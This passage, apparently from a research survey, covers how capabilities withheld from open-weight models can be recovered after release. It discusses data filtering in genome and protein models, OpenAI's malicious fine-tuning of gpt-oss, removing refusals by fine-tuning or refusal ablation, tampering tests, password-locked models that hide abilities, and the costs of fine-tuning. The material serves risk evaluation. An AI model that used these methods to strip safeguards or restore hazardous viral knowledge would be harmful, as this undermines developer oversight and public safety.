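A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards they tested held up when they both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

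Anyone can run a filtered model in a scaffold with a search tool that finds a paper containing the missing fact and puts it in the prompt. The fact is then available to the model without any change to its weights.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the paper with a search tool gains little from having a model read it. That is a fair point about single facts, but in a long project an agent can read hundreds of papers and relate them to each other, which an untrained person could not do in a reasonable time.

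The experiment doesn't show that filtered models can do this, though. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who has the abstract, so a good score shows only that the model can understand the abstract. A model without background knowledge might still choose the wrong paper or miss an error in it.

### Models of genomes and proteins

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for specialised biological models, which predict DNA or protein sequences much as a language model predicts text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Two teams tried to restore the missing ability in the 7-billion-parameter version.

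In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model's predictions leave at each position. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of about 4. Median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses used for training, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on 12 other viruses. A control model trained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73 on those 12, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

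The retrained model also became slightly better at predicting which mutations help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had little computing power and had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, so their results may understate what someone else could recover.

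In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how far such training carries over to related viruses. When they held back one species and trained the model on others in the same genus, its perplexity on the held-back species fell to the level of harmless sequences within 50 steps, in less than one GPU-hour. When they held back a whole genus, one experiment lowered perplexity by about 20% after 1,000 steps and another produced no significant change after 2,000.

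Training for 2,000 steps raised the correlation between the model's rankings of mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But Wei and colleagues got 0.159 from the original Evo 2 by fitting a simple formula, called a probe, to its internal activity. They conclude that some of the withheld knowledge was already in the model.

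The probe's correlation of 0.159 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method gave about 0.10 on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model not trained on genomes. Most of the 0.159 may therefore reflect general features of large networks or the data used to fit the probe. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say the results do not show a real-world threat.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, because none existed. Maiwald and colleagues solved this problem by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models, although most of it came from a single family of viruses.

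Further training on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the withheld knowledge. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79 and took at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training. The cost rose steeply with model size, as the next table shows for predicting hidden parts of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations.

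| Parameters | Computation needed for full recovery |
|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovering withheld knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is an extrapolation from models of at most 3 billion parameters, each trained only once. Larger models also cost more to train in general, so a higher recovery cost may deter few of the people who can run such a model at all.

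Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so the data filtered out of a biological model is usually easier to obtain than the data withheld from a language model may be. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters people who want to misuse open biological models but does not block them.

### Broad and narrow filters

The evidence so far suggests to Casper and colleagues that filtering out an entire scientific domain can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering out a niche topic does not. The Evo 2 results suggest one reason: a model can learn about a missing species from data on its close relatives. Someone trying to fill a narrow gap therefore has many substitutes for the missing data.

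*Deep Ignorance* and the Evo 2 studies are hard to compare directly because they used different kinds of model, data and test. Maiwald and colleagues varied the filter within one kind of model. At 650 million parameters, their broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as their narrowest but reduced performance on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Broadening the filter therefore helped, but with steeply diminishing returns, and further training reversed the effect of even the broadest filter with little compute.

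Filtering also seems to do little about a model's tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be toxic or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and Casper and colleagues mention that it proved ineffective for gpt-oss. For subjects such as cybersecurity, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, it is unclear whether a developer could filter out one without losing the other.

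Outsiders may not need the original documents to fill a gap in a model's knowledge. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found that training open models on a stronger model's outputs also raised their scores in hazardous domains.

### Test scores and laboratory work

All these experiments measured performance on a computer. In early 2025, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on written tests from about 5% to over 17%.

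Results in the laboratory were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading closed models with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

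The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio between the two groups' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. That group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

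Part of the problem was that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and novices lacked the experience to notice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos can show how to handle equipment.

A fine-tune that restores ten points on WMDP-Bio, or a filter that removes ten, may therefore make very little difference to what a novice can do in a laboratory. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than current ones, and it studied only novices. The same advice might help a trained biologist more, because they already have the manual skills and can spot a wrong reagent.

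## Estimating a model's ceiling before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can learn something about later gains in capability by producing them itself. OpenAI tried this in 2025 with the larger of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how researchers used "malicious fine-tuning" to try to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. Other developers had mostly reported how often an open model refused harmful requests, which reveals little because anyone can train the refusals away.

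OpenAI also tracks a third severe risk, self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The team did no malicious fine-tuning for this risk because they judged that gpt-oss was not close to the danger level. They also judged that a little more training would not change this, since the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks.

### The adversary and the comparison models

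The result of such a test depends on the skills and resources of the adversary it imitates. Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary that could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but had machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They played this role using OpenAI's own training software and most effective methods, which few real adversaries would have.

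The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. They tested this version separately from the versions with further training, which helps distinguish the effects of greater compliance from those of greater capability.

The comparison included three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also included Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on R1, to estimate what an open model could do with a web browser. The closed model was o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" on its risk scale. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

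### Results in biology

The biology training also used reinforcement learning. The model had a web browser and learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. It practised on public and internal sets of biology questions and on a synthetic set about finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind experts at finding these mistakes. The table compares the trained model with the others on OpenAI's four main tests.

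| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people rarely write down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in biological protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | Level with all three, within error |
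| TroubleshootingBench | Working out what went wrong in an experiment | Lower | Significantly higher |

Training raised many of the scores substantially. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and the trained model passed the experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the trained model still fell short of the experts' 54%, despite extra practice at finding errors. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, which let the model look things up. The biology training itself apparently added less.

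TroubleshootingBench was the only one of the four on which gpt-oss clearly led the other open models, and it also led them before the extra training. The questions come from protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that are not available online, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the lead. This suggests that gpt-oss's largest advance over existing open models in biology was already present in the released model.

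SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more tests. On these tests, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, although OpenAI's summary describes it as weaker. It did 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

The gap between o3 and the High level is also hard to estimate. Wallace and colleagues give no figure for it, and OpenAI had begun treating another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. A model roughly equal to o3 may therefore need only a modest improvement to reach the High level.

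To look for further gains, the team had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and took the most common answer, but this did not raise scores. They also checked whether gpt-oss had lost much capability because OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in its training data. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets, was about as good as gpt-oss at general reasoning and, after the researchers removed its refusals, at biology.

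Wallace and colleagues infer that training gpt-oss on more biology text might bring no quick gains. That may be true of ordinary biology text, but OpenAI had used a separate filter to remove hazardous documents, and the comparison with o4-mini doesn't show what those documents would add. Wallace and colleagues list putting them back as a possible source of further gains.

### Results in cybersecurity

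For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles from high-school, college and uncategorised competitions. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools installed and could browse the web, except for pages that contained solutions. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional puzzles for the final test. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

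The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

The scoring may hide some progress because a puzzle counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time will solve it at least once in 12 independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7^12, or about 99%. If training doubled its success rate to 60%, the score for that puzzle would hardly change. But the improvement would matter to an attacker who gets only one try at a live system, and reinforcement learning is often best at producing this kind of reliability.

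Two other techniques also had little effect, with neither raising scores by more than four percentage points. In one, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful runs by an internal precursor to o3. In the other, they had gpt-oss propose several actions at each step and choose the best.

They then estimated how far repeated attempts could take an attacker. Ordinary independent attempts follow the formula for pass@k given earlier. Attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the researchers added a correction:

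pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α expresses how much new each further attempt contributes. With α = 1, the attempts are independent. With a smaller α, k attempts are worth fewer than k independent ones. From a curve fitted to their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles.

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt solves 20% of them. About 6 independent attempts would then solve 75%, so 367 real attempts would solve only as many as about 6 independent ones.

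The researchers think that 367 attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code in private, but would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Cost is a weaker deterrent, since the attempts would total less than $4,000 at about $10 each, the average cost of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber runs in 2026, though those runs used other models. However, the formula assumes that the score eventually approaches 100%. If some of the puzzles are beyond the model, more attempts won't solve them.

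### Why the cyber training added so little

Removing refusals and giving the model a browser helped most in biology but did almost nothing in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

Most of the remaining failures came from weak general agent skills and had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood its tools' time limits, wrote tool calls that the software could not parse, ignored hints, and abandoned promising approaches or guessed the flag. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on such skills before release, and Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred puzzles added little.

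This explanation fits the larger gain that Cyber-Zero's training gave Qwen3-32B, which probably had much less training as an agent beforehand. It also fits the small, uncertain gain that METR found with GPT-4.

But if OpenAI is right about the cause, the small gain is poor evidence of a low ceiling. A better way to train agents would then improve the model's cyber performance too, even without security data. A scaffold that enforces time limits and repairs malformed tool calls could remove some of the failures without any training, as Wei and colleagues' rewritten workflow did. OpenAI's experiment shows that its mid-2025 methods could produce little further improvement on these tests, but it can't rule out larger gains from methods developed later.

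### How firm the ceiling is

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the maximum. Their scaffolds were simple, with a browser or a terminal, although other researchers had gotten better results by dividing the work among several agents. Their training data was small and uneven. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did no further pretraining, which Cursor later used on Kimi K2.5.

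The teachers available at the time also limited the estimate. OpenAI's team gained nothing from imitating a precursor to o3, but s1's developers found it worthwhile to replace their first teacher as soon as a new one appeared. By mid-2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, a much stronger teacher. Nobody has reported whether gpt-oss would learn more from such a teacher, and OpenAI could not have tested this in 2025.

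The rival open models had no malicious fine-tuning and mostly no browser, so the study underestimates what they could do. This errs on the safe side for OpenAI's question of how much gpt-oss would add to what was already available, because it makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison. But it leaves the other models' ceilings unknown, so the study doesn't show how dangerous open models as a group could have become in August 2025.

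A few features of the study raise the estimate instead. OpenAI's training methods were better than most adversaries', and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The trained model may therefore overstate how capable a novice could have made gpt-oss on release day, though it probably understates what a skilled team could do with it a year later.

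Outsiders can't easily check this estimate of the ceiling, because OpenAI described its training only in general terms and did not release the dangerous versions. Both are sensible precautions, but they mean the estimate relies on one team's best effort. It would be much more trustworthy if a second team had started from the same weights and reached about the same scores.

### The safety gap

A method that takes fewer resources is to remove a model's safeguards without adding new skills. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives developers software for this. The software can fine-tune the model to comply with harmful requests or use refusal ablation, which suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. It runs the same tests before and after the safeguards are removed, and the difference between the scores is the safety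 gap.

In FAR.AI's tests on the Llama 3 family, the gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards often widened as the models got larger. A small gap can mean that the model has little dangerous ability or that its safeguards did not work, so a developer has to look at both scores and not just the difference.

The gpt-oss results illustrate that the safety gap doesn't capture every way a model can improve after release. On Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored zero, so the safety gap equaled the refusal-free version's score. On the cyber tests, the model never refused, so there was no gap to measure, but a better scaffold or a later training method could still have raised its scores.

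FAR.AI also acknowledges that its toolkit has only two methods for removing safeguards and uses small datasets. A model that resists both methods could still be vulnerable to another.

### Tampering tests

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader family of tests. Most safety evaluations change only the input, for example by rewording a harmful request until the model answers it. In a tampering test, the evaluator changes the model's weights or internal activity, as people can do with an open-weight model. Che and colleagues also use tampering to look for weaknesses to prompts that testers have not thought of, since an ability that surfaces after a small change to the weights may also surface in response to an unusual input.

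Casper and colleagues list other kinds of tampering besides fine-tuning that can damage a model's safeguards, including merging, quantization, distillation and pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Researchers studying tamper resistance have mostly ignored these methods. The outcome of fine-tuning can also depend on the training data, the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. A safeguard that withstands one combination of these may fail against another, and testing every combination is impractical.

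Researchers also have no agreed unit for how hard a model is to tamper with. They count training steps, tokens, computation or human effort, so two developers can each report a resistant model without their results being comparable. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tests will lead evaluators to miss dangerous abilities and encourage developers to build superficial safeguards that happen to pass. A developer that tests its model on the same attack it defended against learns very little about how well the model resists other attacks.

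### Abilities hidden on purpose

When extra training fails to raise a model's score, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Researchers can study the difference by hiding a known ability in a model. They train a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see how much of the ability they can recover without the password. Studies of these "password-locked" models use this method, as does *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). Casper and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* among the evidence that fine-tuning and other modifications can bring out harmful capabilities in models that seem fairly safe as released.

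The result is easy to express as a share:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (original score − locked score).

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of programming problems before the researchers lock it with a password and 10% afterwards. If fine-tuning without the password raises its score to 50%, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 lost percentage points, or 80%. A developer could check its own testers the same way, by hiding a harmless skill in a copy of the model, giving the copy to the team that does its malicious fine-tuning, and measuring how much of the skill the team recovers.

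Cyber-Zero (Zhuo et al.) includes a similar result, found by accident. A small software-repair model solved no security puzzles until it received Cyber-Zero's training. An evaluator who tested the model only before that training would have called it harmless.

These experiments are a limited guide to real models. Researchers hide the ability by training the model to suppress it, and a recently suppressed ability may be easier to restore than one the model has never shown. The experiments also test only elicitation, so a team that recovers every locked skill could still fail to foresee what a model will learn from new data or a better teacher model.

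### Lower bounds and upper estimates

If an actor could build the same set-up as a tester, the model's effective capability for that actor is at least as high as the set-up's true performance, because effective capability is the maximum across all the set-ups the actor could build. Malicious fine-tuning therefore gives a lower bound on effective capability. An ordinary release test does too, but the bound from malicious fine-tuning is much higher and more useful.

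A tester can get closer to an upper bound by giving the model help that a real user would not have. The table compares the main options.

| Test | What the score says about effective capability |
|---|---|
| The released model, answering ordinary questions | A lower bound, possibly far too low if the model refuses |
| Safeguards removed, no new training | A lower bound that includes concealed abilities but no later improvements |
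| Malicious fine-tuning | A higher lower bound for a skilled actor; may be too high for a novice |
| Many attempts, with the correct answers used to pick the best | Often above what a user without a good checker could get, but can miss abilities that new data or a stronger teacher would add |
| Hints or essential documents supplied | Above what the model could do unaided; shows what becomes possible if a user or scaffold overcomes that obstacle |

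None of these tests gives a strict upper bound, because no test can include a method that nobody has invented. Failure on the more generous tests is still informative. If a model cannot complete an attack even after the tester points out each weakness, a better search tool alone is unlikely to make it succeed. A model that fails without hints may be stuck at only one step.

In the gpt-oss tests on simulated networks, every model failed without hints, so the scores could not distinguish a model that was missing one idea from one that was far from a solution. A developer estimating a ceiling would want to know how many hints the model needed and whether further training reduced that number.

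### Inkling and current practice

Few developers publish tests of this kind. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since done a fine-tuning study of Inkling, the model it released in July 2026.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of safety testing for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and FAR.AI covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company also fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk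 beyond that of existing open models.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the altered models as "refusal-suppressed variants" that the company used to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. The card gives no scores for them and mentions no additional training in biology or cybersecurity. From this description, the test seems closer to a measurement of the safety gap than to OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more capable. Without the scores, readers cannot tell how large the gap was or how close the company came to a different conclusion.

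The card's other results somewhat support the conclusion. On every reasoning, coding and agent benchmark it lists, at least one existing open-weight model scored higher than Inkling. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Inkling scored 77.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 80.6%.

However, these comparisons involve models as released, and Thinking Machines designed Inkling for people to modify. Willison quotes the company's description of it as a good base for customisation through Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can change how models rank, as it did when *CyberFactory*'s retrained Qwen model overtook the newer GLM-5.2. Thinking Machines recognised part of this problem. Inkling did not advance the frontier of dangerous capability, but the company still asked whether being able to customise it would make harmful abilities easier to use.

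In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler argues that companies underestimate the risks of their models because they do not test versions specially trained for a dangerous task. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was doing so. The gpt-oss study is an example of the testing Adler asks for, at least in biology and cybersecurity.

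A commenter on the article who helped start this kind of testing in 2022 recalled warning that it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Colleagues had agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually. Almost three years later, the commenter was surprised that it was still not normal practice.

Another commenter objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on release day, because people later fine-tune it and build scaffolds for it. Someone agreed but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and do not appear to test those either. A developer can test these versions without forecasting what outsiders will invent, and has already paid to train them.

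## Who can improve a released model, and at what cost

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an adversary with machine-learning experts and a seven-figure computing budget. Many improvements cost far less. The price depends heavily on the model's size, because a model has to fit in a computer's memory before anyone can run or train it.

### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users can use published jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Well-resourced actors have private data as well as computing power.

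Storing a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 8 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, takes 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100 processors. Training takes more memory because the software also stores several numbers about how each parameter is changing. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 64 gigabytes for the small model, which fits on one H100. V3 would need about 10,700 gigabytes, enough to fill 134 H100s before counting the memory for the text being processed.

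The table applies the four groups to models of these two sizes.

| Actor | Model with a few billion parameters | Model with hundreds of billions or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it at home, with other people's fine-tunes and scaffolds | Mostly use it through a company that hosts it |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune it on one machine | Build scaffolds for a hosted copy; with a large server, run or lightly fine-tune a compressed copy |
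| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights, use reinforcement learning and test many versions | Fine-tune it on a rented cluster and build specialised agents |
| Well-resourced actors | Anything the developer could do | Continue the original training and run large-scale reinforcement learning, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 |

Real groups don't always fit these categories. A criminal gang may have plenty of money but no machine-learning engineer, and a biologist may know what to ask a model but not how to train one. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) therefore rates money, technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure and time horizon separately. Time matters particularly with open weights because someone who can wait a year may find that others have already done the difficult work.

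### Low-rank adapters

Skilled developers can avoid most of the memory cost of training by using an adapter. A language model keeps most of its weights in large grids called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

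new matrix = W + B × A,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. B × A has the same shape as W, so the adapter can change every entry, but training adjusts only the 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in A and B. That is 0.8% as many as in W. In exchange, the adapter can make only changes that follow a fairly simple pattern across the matrix, so it probably suits new habits better than a large body of new facts.

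Suppose a model has 32 layers and a developer adds adapters to four such matrices in each layer. Together the adapters contain 16.8 million numbers, as many as a single full matrix. At two bytes per number, the file is about 34 megabytes, which anyone with the base model can download in seconds.

Because the original weights don't change, the developer can also compress them during training. At four bits per weight, V3 shrinks to about 336 gigabytes and fits on one eight-processor server with room for an adapter. In principle, somebody with a single server could fine-tune a model that would otherwise need 134 processors, but long agent runs take up a lot of additional memory.

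### The price of training and running a model

Zeng and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 points with 96 GPU-hours of fine-tuning. Renting an H100 cost $2.50 to $3 an hour in early 2026, according to Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues in *PostTrainBench* (2026). At those prices, the training would cost $240 to $288. The next table shows the costs of some other runs, calculated the same way. The largest is a test for AI research agents that OpenRSI, an open research community, is planning.

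| Training run | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench task, on a model of up to 4 billion parameters | 10 | $25–30 |
| Zeng and colleagues' fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model | 96 | $240–290 |
| DeepSWE's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model | 9,200 | $23,000–28,000 |
| OpenRSI's post-training task on a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model | 20,864 | $52,000–63,000 |

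These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and training data. Zeng and colleagues trained on 8,209 successful runs by closed models. If each run had cost only a dollar, the data would have cost about 30 times as much as the training.

Running a very large model can cost more than training a medium-sized one. V3 at one byte per weight needs two eight-processor servers, which together rent for $40 to $48 an hour, or roughly $29,000 to $35,000 a month. A month's rent is more than DeepSWE's entire training run cost. Someone who needs the compressed version for one ten-hour night would pay $200 to $240.

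Commercial hosts are cheaper still because many customers share the hardware. The UK AI Security Institute used a commercial host's price to estimate that DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 a run. But a host might not offer an obscure modified version, and it can refuse a customer.

Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes money and expertise. Expertise seems to be the larger obstacle. Renting 17 servers, enough to hold V3 during full fine-tuning, would cost $8,000 to $10,000 a day, which many companies could afford for a week. Far fewer companies employ people who can keep the servers' 136 processors training together without the run failing.

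Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, says that the resources required are rapidly making complete post-training at the level of the leading developers less accessible. Lambert presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

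Longer practice tasks are part of the reason. In one day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes for software engineering. DeepSWE trained for 200 steps. If the attempts in each step took 93 minutes to finish, the attempts alone would take 13 days.

An outsider doesn't have to repeat a released model's post-training, because the downloaded weights already include its effects. But if further progress depends on ever larger training runs, fewer outsiders will be able to produce the biggest gains themselves.

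### Sharing an improved version

People who can't improve a model themselves may still be able to use an improved one, since a single professional team can upload its version for everybody. The team pays for training once, and each user pays only to run the model.

Most downloads go to a tiny share of models, and few of the best fine-tunes have useful documentation, so the typical user probably doesn't find them. This offers little protection against misuse, because a determined person can search longer.

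Model size limits sharing more reliably. Anyone with a decent computer can use an improved 7-billion-parameter model, but only people who can rent a server or find someone to host the model can use an improved version of V3. The improvement may still spread if someone uses the large model to train a small one.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Some companies now offer model training as a paid service. Customers of Tinker, from Thinking Machines, for example, fine-tune models on the company's hardware. Adapters suit this arrangement because the host can keep one copy of a large model in memory and load a different small adapter for each customer. Developers who could not assemble their own cluster can then fine-tune a very large model.

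Hosted services give more people access to fine-tuning but also restore some oversight, because the host can inspect training data, test the finished model and close an account. Thinking Machines lists hosted fine-tuning, monitored APIs and vetting of defenders as possible stages of a gradual release.

Hosts can't fully oversee fine-tuning by checking the data, because harmless-looking data can weaken a model's safeguards. They also can't monitor a trained model once a customer downloads it. If the base model's weights are already public, as Inkling's are, anyone the host turns away can train a copy elsewhere. Hosted fine-tuning therefore controls access much better when the weights remain private.

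### AI agents that fine-tune other models

AI agents are starting to supply the engineering skill too. Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well they do it. An agent receives a raw language model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and one H100 GPU for 10 hours. It gets no training data or starter code, so it has to find or write its own. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

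The four open-weight base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Pairing each model with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own tuning improved scores less.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma-3-4B better at writing short programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and began training on about 203,000 examples. The training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and trained once more on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. Anthropic's fees came to $4.62, and the processor would have cost less than $30.

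The best agent in the March 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their own developers tuned. Much of the agent's gain came from fixing the format of the answers. The untrained models scored 18.1% when Rank and colleagues gave them a more suitable prompt with worked examples.

By November the scores were much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2% in the company's Codex software. The paper's own system, running the open-weight GLM-5.2, reached 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The system first picks promising training methods from a library of over 300 research papers. Separate agents then propose an experiment, carry it out and analyse the result, changing one part of the process at a time to identify what helped. The next table compares these results with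 the earlier ones.

| Test | Untrained, with worked examples | Claude Opus 4.6, March | *TrainExplorer* with GLM-5.2, November | Developers' own versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| Calling software functions | 1.7% | 75.9% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 45.0% | 41.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Short programs | 31.5% | 24.7% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
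| Difficult science questions | 22.6% | 25.5% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11.4% | 29.2% |

In March, function calling was the only test on which the agent clearly beat the worked examples. The November system beat them on every test, so better formatting can no longer account for most of the gain.

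The agent's models are still worse overall than the developers' official versions, which anyone can download for free, so for most purposes they add nothing to effective capability. The exception is function calling, where a cheap run aimed at one narrow skill did add capability. The agent could ignore everything except that skill, while the developers had to make their models good at many things. Someone with a real project could also start from the official version, which the benchmark forbids, though there would probably be less left to gain.

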